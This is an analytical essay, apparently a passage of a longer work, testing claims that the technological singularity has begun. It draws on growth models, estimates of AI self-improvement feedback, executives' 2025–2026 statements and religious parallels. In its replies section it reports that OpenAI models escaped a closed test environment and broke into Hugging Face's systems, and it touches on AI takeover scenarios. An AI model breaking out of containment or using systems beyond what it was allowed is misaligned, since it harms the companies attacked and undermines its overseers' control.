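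When 13 November 2026 came, most coverage treated the paper as a curiosity and explained the fall in birth rates. UA.News and Origo both described the model as exponential, a confusion that also appeared in writing about technology. That description leaves the predicted doomsday unexplained, because an exponential curve fitted to the same figures would not have produced one.

### Later dates from longer records

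Other researchers have fitted similar equations to more data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, 2001) uses economic output and stock market indices as well as population, and puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, and took this as a sign that a change to a new regime had begun. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) fits gross world product over about twelve thousand years. Its model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates, with a median of 2047.

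The 1960 range ends in 2032 and Johansen and Sornette's begins in 2042, so the two do not overlap. Both are valid as statistics, but they measure only how far noise in the data could shift the date if the equation holds. They leave out the chance that it doesn't hold, which was the larger risk in 1960.

A forecast of a singularity in output on a given date must also explain why growth would keep accelerating after population growth has slowed. In the essay *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes an earlier loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. Smaller families broke the loop, so the singularity, in his words, "was cancelled". He suggests that AI might restore the loop because money could then be used to build researchers. Economists have studied how machines could have a similar effect by replacing workers in production or by replacing researchers.

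### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used "Singularity" for a boundary after which computing and AI sharply accelerate economic growth. He argued that the key question is how easily information capital (computers and software) can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, firms can replace a scarce input fairly easily, and when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, suppose output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labour and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and that capital grows from one unit to a thousand while labour stays at one unit.

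- With σ = 1.25, output rises about 96 times, and capital's share of income rises from 50 to 80 percent.
- With σ = 0.8, output rises only about 8 times, and capital's share falls to 15 percent. Even unlimited capital could never raise output more than 16 times.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Robin Hanson, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set σ to 1.25, held labour constant and let capital become 10 percent more effective each year. Capital's share slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes. Output does not become infinite at any date. Once production depends almost entirely on capital, and if people save a fixed share of their income, the model has the same form as Kurzweil's double exponential. So Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a change in the speed of growth, which is looser than its meaning in the doomsday equation.

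Nordhaus asked what the approach of such a change should look like in economic statistics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a page that follows his indicators, lists these among them:

- Capital and labour are good substitutes (σ above 1).
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The ratio of capital to output is rising, and perhaps accelerating.
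- Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital.

A sixth indicator also concerns productivity growth.

Hanson reports that the best estimates contradicted four of the six predictions. The most direct failure was that productivity growth was slowing. Capital was also not accumulating ever faster relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both been rising, as the theory requires, but slowly. Capital's share of income should approach 100 percent near the singularity. If it stood at 40 percent and rose by half a point a year, it would take 120 years to get there. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near", which a forum post, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, interprets as not before 2100.

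The tests are good at ruling out a slow transition that is already well advanced. They are much worse at ruling out a sudden one, because companies have to adopt a new technology before it affects national statistics. A positive result can also have other causes. For example, capital's share of income could rise because firms gain monopoly power rather than because machines replace workers.

### The economic signs since 2025

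The productivity test has become less clearly negative. According to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, productivity growth doubled in 2025. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot (Fortune, 2026).

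One year of fast productivity growth doesn't show that the growth rate is rising, because annual figures vary a lot. American productivity also grew quickly for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed. Several years in a row, each with faster growth than the last, would be much stronger evidence.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks several indicators together to avoid reading too much into one number. It uses set rules to decide whether each indicator shows evidence of a takeoff and how strong that evidence is. These rules partly serve as resolution criteria, but the lab cautions that signs consistent with explosive growth are "not necessarily proof" that it is coming.

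In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investors' spending to infer expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. At that rate, an economy doubles roughly every ten years and is about thirty times as large after fifty. This would be far faster than recent growth, but it is still exponential, so output would not become infinite at any finite date. The estimate also depends on companies' beliefs, which may be wrong.

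Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate and lower labour's share of income. They treat automated research separately, because machines that do research can improve themselves. Whether growth reaches a singularity in finite time depends on how strong this feedback is.

### The condition for reaching infinity

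Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define an AI singularity as capability becoming infinite at a finite time. In the simplest version of their model, capability I grows according to

dI/dt = a·I^p

where a is a positive constant. The exponent p is the feedback elasticity. It says by what percentage the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at T = I0^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I0 is its starting level. If p is 1 or less, it never does.

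The threshold is sharp, and a small difference in p eventually has a large effect. In the table below, capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, so a = 0.1.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 30 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | no value |

With p = 1.2, the formula gives T = 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 years. With p = 0.8, the growth rate falls from 10 to 5 percent over the same 50 years, but capability still grows 32-fold, so this kind of slowdown can look like rapid progress to people living through it.

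To estimate p, an analyst compares the speed of improvement at two levels. For example, the doomsday equation has a p of about 2, so when the population doubles, the number of people added each year should quadruple. World population doubled from 3 to 6 billion between 1960 and about 1999, but the yearly increase rose only from roughly 65 million to 80 million, which gives a p of about 0.3.

Jafari and colleagues propose running the same test on AI benchmark scores, but this is harder because no one has identified a natural zero for capability. Suppose a system's score rises from 10 to 20 while its yearly gain rises from 1 point to 2. Both have doubled, so p is 1 and growth is exponential. If the test's publisher adds 100 to every score, the same rise becomes 110 to 120. The yearly gain has still doubled, but the score has risen by only 9 percent, and p comes out at about 8. Such a change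 of scale does not affect whether capability ever becomes infinite, but it does affect the p an analyst would measure from real scores. Jafari and colleagues' claim that their results do not depend on such changes is therefore true only of the first.

Capability also cannot become infinite on their own scale, whatever the value of p, because the scale measures how far a system's errors on fixed benchmarks have fallen toward an irreducible minimum. A system that reached the minimum on every benchmark would have a finite score that no system could exceed.

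Their argument is stronger for physical limits, such as a data centre's power supply and the rate at which it can move data. In their model, a cap on power rules out a singularity if the improvement from each unit of power grows no faster than in proportion to capability. If it grows faster than that, capability could still reach infinity despite the cap, so the argument again depends on an elasticity that somebody has to measure.

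### An estimate for AI research in 2026

Economists and AI researchers attempted a measurement in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a system of given ability. They add up two kinds of feedback:

- Existing algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
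- Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find further improvements.

The sum of these elasticities plays the same role as p. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop through AI is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or computers. If the loop strengthens to 0.9, the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates even if people add neither. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration" and uses "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time.

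Acceleration need not lead to an explosion, because the elasticities can fall. If training requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing, efficiency can only double. Progress then speeds up briefly and stalls until the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues use cases like this to dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Good's argument has a gap between "better" machines and human intelligence being left "far behind", and their analysis fills it with something that researchers could measure.

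Their rough estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It is easiest to follow a 1 percent improvement in algorithms around the loop:

1. The improvement raises the index by about 0.065 points, judging from how scores have risen with computing power.
2. More capable AI adds to the effective amount of research. How much each index point adds is the main unknown.
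3. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research eventually gives about 1 percent better algorithms.

For the loop to sustain itself, each gain of 0.065 points must make research at least 1 percent more productive, or about 15 percent per full point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

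The paper then estimates the actual figure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent a point, well short of 15. On these numbers, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on. The improvements shrink toward zero and, including the first, total a little over 2 percent.

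This calculation is useful, but its inputs are too uncertain to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to 10-fold when all stages of development are counted. The next table shows the strength of the loop recalculated with these figures, with all else unchanged. The loop would sustain itself if its strength were above 1.

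| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Engineers twice as productive | Engineers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Five of the six combinations fall below the threshold, some far below. The sixth, which uses the highest figure for both inputs, reaches it, but would fall below if research effort has grown faster than the authors assume. They suspect that it recently has, because OpenAI has sharply increased the computing it uses for coding by AI. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is too small to justify much confidence. The authors also think the loop is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

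Even a loop above the threshold might not show up in Nordhaus's indicators for some time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could get better at improving AI for several years while doing little for nursing or construction. Shortages of data, chips or electricity could also weaken the loop. But AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more chips, creating another loop that the 15 percent threshold leaves out.

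### What happens before the date

No real population or economy can become infinite, so these equations must fail before their singular dates, but they do not predict how. For example, two planets' populations could follow the same hyperbolic curve up to 5 billion, after which one settles at 10 billion because families become smaller and the other collapses because a plague kills most people. A statistician who had only the figures up to 5 billion would calculate the same singular date for both planets.

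Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that the population "annihilates itself" on the date of the singularity, while Johansen and Sornette expected a new regime. Both outcomes are interpretations they added to the mathematics. Predicting what replaces the curve requires studying whatever will stop the growth, such as how many children people want or how much electricity a data centre can get.

The singular date also does not predict when the equation will fail. The date fitted in 1960 was uncertain by only five and a half years either way, but the birth rate alone guaranteed that the equation would fail by about 2007, two decades before that date. Real population growth had already dropped below the curve's growth about thirty years before 2007.

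## The claims of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Since June 2025, the heads of several AI companies have said that the singularity has already begun or is close. The doomsday equation gave a specific date, but these executives offered no equation and mostly no threshold, so anyone who wants to check their claims first has to work out what each of them meant.

### What the executives said

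Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), dates the essay to 10 June 2025.

Altman's main evidence was that AI had begun to speed up research, including research on AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it differed from a system rewriting its own code without help. He also expected income from AI to pay for more data centres, and robots to build more robots. He thought people would get used to each new wonder, so the singularity would happen "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve". But a smooth exponential curve has no boundary that could serve as an event horizon, so the essay gives readers no way to find the point that Altman thinks we have passed.

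Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, posted "We have entered the Singularity" on 4 January 2026, according to the personal blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026). Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, also quotes him calling 2026 "the year of the Singularity". That same week, LaPresse (2026) reported that he had described the singularity on a podcast as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". By 31 January he sounded more modest. AI agents had started posting to each other on a new social network, Moltbook, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling this "just the very early stages of the singularity".

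Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying he thought people looking back would realize that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". This fuller wording, from Reece (2026), is more cautious than most of the headlines. Some reports date the remark to 20 May, but Albergotti (2026) interviewed him a few hours afterwards and, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, places it on Tuesday 19 May.

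He then told Albergotti that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". At Stanford a few days later, he said it describes the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do. These explanations don't quite fit together, because someone in the foothills of an era has not yet entered it. The second explanation implies a forecast that could fail. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis puts AGI at about 2030, give or take a year.

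Altman dropped his earlier qualifications on the podcast Relentless, in an episode that its host lists under 25 July 2026 (Morse, 2026, *Sam Altman*). "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. He added that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch "in a very not-serious way" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

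Shivam writes in *AI singularity explained* that Musk endorsed Altman's framing. But the Musk post that the article reproduces, "We are in the Singularity", is dated 22 July, three days before the episode came out. Musk repeated the claim about a week later, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Reports also disagree about Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Shivam lists him among those who had used versions of the word "singularity" earlier in the year, but cites only a podcast of 23 March in which Huang said that AGI had effectively arrived. In a July interview with Axios (2026), he dismissed predictions of the end of humanity as "complete nonsense". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* reports that he also called talk of a singularity "all made up". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia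 CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he declared AGI again on 6 September and credited OpenAI's new model, Astra.

Huang believes that AGI is here and that the singularity is made up. These beliefs contradict each other if "singularity" means the era around AGI's arrival, as Hassabis told his Stanford audience, but not if it means runaway self-improvement, because a machine could match human abilities without setting off that process.

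### The replies

Business Insider asked five people who have studied or written about AI about Altman's claim, and Shivam summarizes their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast from someone who thought machines had already taken over the work. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

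Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's systems do not learn from their work after training. As quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control".

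The five were answering different questions, so their answers shouldn't be counted as a vote of four to one. Russell asked who does the research, Agrawal asked whether machines have aims of their own, and Barrat asked whether people can restrain them. Agrawal may be right about aims, but Good's argument doesn't depend on them, because a machine with no aims of its own could still design a better machine whenever an engineer asked for one.

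Barrat's evidence is weak for a different reason. People can lose control of a machine without a singularity, as when a lorry's brakes fail. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology analyst Brian Jackson accepted that escaping from a test environment would be part of a singularity, but he thought the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

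Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, made the more basic complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". This is slightly unfair to Hassabis and Musk, who each gave a rough definition. But Musk did not say what anyone would observe at a point of no return, and Hassabis did not say how many years on either side of AGI belong to its era.

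Shivam takes nearly the opposite view, that the word has "a very specific, very old meaning" which executives now ignore, and traces that meaning to Good in 1965. But Good did not use the word in his argument, and by 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings for it. The term was already unclear when executives began using it, though they blurred it further.

Several critics also questioned the motives behind the claims. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense "to keep the hype afloat". Electrek notes that Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it failed to appear. A bad record and a financial interest are good reasons not to take an executive's word, but showing that the claim is false requires evidence about AI itself.

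### The same claim under different definitions

Marcus tested Altman's claim against several definitions and found it false under every one. The table covers three of the main senses (a self-sustaining loop, Vinge's limit on prediction and Kurzweil's merger) and two weaker ones.

| "We are in the singularity" means | Is it true in late 2026? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people to improve AI | Yes | Nothing likely |
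| Each improvement in AI causes at least as large a further one | Probably not yet | A measured feedback above the threshold |
| People can no longer foresee what comes next | Not for the next year or two | A collapse in the accuracy of forecasts |
| People have merged with AI and become far more intelligent | No | Implants that greatly raise intelligence |
| We live in the era around the arrival of AGI | Unclear | AGI arriving, or failing to arrive, by about 2031 |

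Altman's "larval" self-improvement clearly supports only the first row, which is very easy to satisfy. If any use of tools to make better tools were enough, the singularity would have begun before the invention of writing. Crowcroft points out that the practice is as old as flint tools, and that programmers have long used compilers, which translate code for the machine, to build better software.

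**The loop.** Much of the evidence on automated research comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Shivam reports these findings:

- Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software.
- On an internal test of speeding up training code, the model Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average. A skilled human manages about four times.
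- On one open-ended problem in AI safety, a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two human researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings made by its own models.

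These figures show that AI does a large and growing share of the work, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. If coding takes up half of a 100-day research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much faster research becomes and how much better the resulting AI is, and most of the economists' estimates from September put that feedback below the threshold.

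People also did some of the hardest parts. In the safety experiment, they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic reported that its models still lag well behind in choosing their own goals, and said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Jack Clark, one of its founders, put the decisive step in the future, writing in *Import AI 458* in May that we "might soon be able to build" a system smart enough to develop its own successor (Clark, 2026).

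Model release dates look more like a runaway, at least at first, but they are a poor measure of ability because companies decide what to call a new model and when to release it. According to Forbes figures that Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73. Each gap was about 40 percent as long as the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many models would have come out within the next seven weeks. Instead, the average gap during 2026 has been about 60 days.

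METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a better measure. It rates tasks by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the longest tasks that an AI agent completes at least half the time. That length rose from about four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, which is between seven and eight doublings in about two years. But a steady doubling time only shows exponential growth, which people could also produce by adding chips and researchers every year. Progress that kept accelerating while those inputs stayed the same would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

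Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make a different objection in a University of Sydney article (2026). They write that a model never edits its own weights (the numbers it acquires in training) while running, and that people start every round of improvement. Both points seem correct, but they don't rule out runaway improvement. If an engineer had to press a button to start each round, and each round took half as long as the last, the growth would still be explosive.

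Altman's essay contains good evidence against his metaphor of an event horizon, past which prediction is supposed to fail. In June 2025, he predicted that people in the 2030s would love their families and swim in lakes, and that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. If that counts as a novel insight, Altman predicted it correctly a year ahead.

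Failed forecasts alone would not prove that the singularity has begun. Musk's mistakes about AGI may only show that he is overconfident. A better test would compare the same kind of forecast over many years. Suppose a group answers a hundred yes-or-no questions each January about the coming twelve months. Random guessing would get about 50 right. If the group got 80 right in 2016 and 79 in 2021 but only 55 in 2026, that would suggest that the limit on foresight had fallen to less than a year.

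Hassabis put the limit further off, at ten years. He told his Stanford audience what he expected in that time and said that it was hard to predict beyond it. But few people in 1985 could have described 1995 in much detail either, so a ten-year limit is weak evidence of anything new.

**The merger** of people with computers is the easiest sense to judge. Brain implants let some paralysed people control computers, but they have not made anybody noticeably more intelligent, let alone a million times more. Altman writes in his essay that "the merge happens slowly", and mentions high-bandwidth links between brains and computers as a breakthrough that might come by about 2035.

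Close reliance on AI is a weak test of whether people have merged with it, because many people have long relied just as closely on notebooks and spectacles. A defender who used that test could count the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Altman, already rely closely on AI. Kurzweil set a stricter test, a huge gain in intelligence, and nobody has met it yet.

### A crossing that nobody feels

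Bostrom told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know from the inside when we enter the singularity. In the passage The Week quoted, someone who falls into a black hole will "glide over" the event horizon and is then cut off from the rest of the universe, although everything "still seems the same as before". If the same is true of AI, the fact that life in 2026 seems ordinary is not evidence against Altman's claim.

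A traveller falling into a very large black hole would indeed feel nothing as she crossed the event horizon, but she could calculate when she crossed it from the black hole's mass, her distance from it and a tested theory of gravity. A theory of how strongly AI feeds back into AI research could likewise show when the singularity began, if researchers had tested the theory and could measure its inputs. Until then, an unnoticed crossing is only a possibility, and it would have been equally possible in 2016.

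Economists face a similar problem when they date recessions. In December 2008, a committee of American economists announced that a recession had begun a year earlier. Most people had not noticed when it started, and the committee could not have been sure at the time. It could settle the question later because it had agreed measures, such as employment and income, and the authority to decide. There are no agreed measures for the singularity, and no committee has agreed authority to decide whether it has begun.

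The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks we will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that feeling that we live at a critical moment is not evidence that we do. Kelly made the same objection to Kurzweil's curves. But the objection doesn't support Seth's conclusion about hindsight, because someone looking back along a purely exponential curve will find no special point either.

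Hindsight helps only if the pattern of growth changes. If some ability doubles every year until 2026 and every six months afterwards, it grows fourfold instead of twofold in the year after the change, and anyone with a decent measure of it could see the difference.

Altman's claim is also hard to disprove because the singularity he describes feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on Altman's version, each new AI capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If dramatic events such as the Hugging Face break-in confirm the singularity, and calm shows only that it is gentle, then neither is much of a test of the claim.

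Marcus's evidence has a similar weakness. He points to companies that boasted of replacing workers with AI and then quietly rehired people. The rehiring is evidence against the idea that machines can do everybody's job, but we can infer little from it about what happens inside AI laboratories. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion there could take far longer to change daily life.

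Musk's "point of no return" is also hard to test. Marcus replies that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and he is right about the physical means. But people might be able to stop and still never agree to. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. Shivam quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Musk would be wrong if people did stop, but if they carried on for another twenty years, nobody could tell whether they had been unable to turn back or had chosen not to.

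### Questions that leave out the word

Forecasters who want a clear answer usually ask about something else. One long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Its resolution criteria require "a single unified software system" that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it, and in which it may have to handle images and audio as well as text;
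- assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model", or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- score at least 75 percent in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on a large set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

This question has an event and clear thresholds, and forecasters predict the date. Metaculus staff settle borderline cases, such as whether a Turing test was well designed. But the criteria leave out everything that made the singularity seem important. A system could meet all four without ever designing a successor, and the question would stay open if a system set off runaway progress in AI research but could not assemble a model car.

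Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a bet running to the end of 2027 on ten harder tasks, including writing a screenplay of Oscar quality and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. By Marcus's own count, current AI can do at most two of the ten. Marcus describes the list as a comparison with the best humans. This is more accurate than Roytburg's description of it as a way to test whether a machine can match a well-educated adult, since very few well-educated adults could win a Nobel Prize. Several of the tasks require judging quality, so the result will also depend on who the judges are.

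Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposes watching real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise as soon as people expect rapid growth. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. Anyone can read the real rate from the yield on inflation-protected US government bonds.

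Halperin told Roytburg that real rates had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, partly because technology companies were spending so much on data centres, but he doesn't think this rise is close to what a singularity would produce. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term government bonds fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases, which suggests that the new models disappointed investors.

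To turn this into a forecast, someone would have to add a threshold and a date. One version might be that the real yield on ten-year bonds will stay above 6 percent for three consecutive months before the end of 2032. Anyone could check the result in public records, without making subjective judgments such as whether a screenplay is good.

But an interest rate measures what investors expect, and they may be wrong. An AI company could have a self-sustaining loop running for months before bond investors believed it. Heavy government borrowing could push rates up even without AI. Rates could also rise because people feared that AI would soon kill them, since they would have little reason to save for old age. A real rate of 10 percent would therefore fit a widespread expectation of extinction about as well as Altman's hopes for the 2030s.

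## Whether the technological and mystical senses are one idea

Forecasters can replace "singularity" with a question about interest rates or a model car, but such questions leave out the promise of salvation that many people hear in the word. Krüger quotes a character in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) who calls the singularity "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". The joke combines the Rapture with mystical union, which are different beliefs. In the Rapture, which many American evangelicals expect, Jesus lifts all living believers into the sky at once, whereas mystical union, as the *Cloud* author described it, happens to one soul at a time. Scholars who find religion in the futurists' singularity have mostly compared it with the Rapture and other beliefs about the end of the world, so even a perfect match with those beliefs would not show that futurists and contemplatives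 share an idea.

### The likeness to an apocalypse

The best-known comparison comes from a scholar of religion, Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*. He finds three features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world in popular books on robotics and AI:

- People feel alienated in the world as it is.
- They long for a heavenly new world.
- They expect a transformation that will let them live there in purified bodies.

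In the technological version, people frustrated by their bodies' limits copy their minds into machines and live in a virtual world. They become immortal because they can make as many copies as they like.

Geraci's description fits the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described how a machine could scan a brain and run it as a simulation while biological humanity slowly died out. It also fits Kurzweil, but fits Good and Vinge much less well. An engineer could accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and still enjoy having a body and hope the explosion never happens. Geraci has described what some futurists want rather than what "singularity" means.

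Krüger, who says he is not judging whether the singularity is feasible, points out several more similarities. Kurzweil promises an escape from ageing, illness and death, as Christianity does. He also publishes milestones leading up to the singularity, much as the Book of Revelation lists disasters leading up to the Last Judgment. Krüger cites a German scholar, Ernst Benz, who found that Christians had often expected history to speed up as its end approached. But Krüger also traces the idea of accelerating progress to the Enlightenment. The historian Edward Gibbon, a sharp critic of the Church, described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning" and then increasing "with redoubled velocity".

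Krüger also points out differences. Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge said that people could know almost nothing about the world after the singularity. In the Christian and Jewish traditions, salvation depends on God's judgment of how people have lived. The futurists Krüger studied offer immortality to everyone alive at the time, however badly they have behaved.

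*The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, the evangelical author of the 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth*. Lindsey thought the last events of history could take place within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. He expected the Rapture, seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist, a thousand years of peace under Jesus, a last revolt, and then a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, then superhuman intelligence to take over progress, and finally intelligence to spread until it fills the universe.

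Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. These similarities alone are weak evidence of a shared idea, because a government's plan for a railway would have them too. A more distinctive similarity is that both men expect matter itself to change. Lindsey thinks Christ will take apart the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together, and Kurzweil thinks intelligence will reorganise matter so that it computes as well as possible.

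Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about what causes the change. In Lindsey's account, God was there from the beginning, and people play almost no part except to make things worse, often with technology. Kurzweil has people build the machines that begin the change, and anything like God appears only at the end.

Some futurists in the 1998 exchange had themselves noticed the likeness to religion. David Brin, a science-fiction writer, saw Vinge's idea as part of a long tradition of hoping for a higher state of existence. People had pursued that state through prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline, and "techno-transcendentalism" now added knowledge and skill to these methods. Brin cited enthusiasm for eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies as earlier examples. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for contemporary society. Max More wrote that the singularity combined technological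 excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", meaning hopes for a coming age of perfection.

Anders Sandberg worried most about a version of the singularity called the "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable. He complained that many discussions closed with the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, and that this ended all inquiry, just as religious believers do with "It is the Will of God". The complaint is fair to some futurists, but the comparison doesn't fit the *Cloud* author, who said that thought could not reach God and then wrote 75 chapters on what to do instead.

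None of these remarks was meant to prove that the singularity would not happen. Brin thought it highly likely, partly because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept", which is not evidence that it will happen. Max More doubted it, but for economic and organisational reasons.

### Where the likeness fails

Good and Vinge proposed a physical cause, which is that machines design better machines. If this happens, engineers can examine the designs, measure the gains and look for whatever slows them down. The union described in the *Cloud* depends on God's grace, which nobody could detect by measuring a hermit's prayers.

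Good and Vinge also left open whether events would turn out well. In 1998 Yudkowsky, an enthusiast, said his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, but he admitted that he didn't know whether it would upgrade people or take them apart "for spare atoms". Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes a current version in which a superintelligent system outsmarts people and destroys everyone. In the *Cloud*, union with God could not be a disaster. Christian accounts of the end do include disasters, but Krüger notes that they also promise resurrection. An AI catastrophe with no resurrection does not closely resemble either belief.

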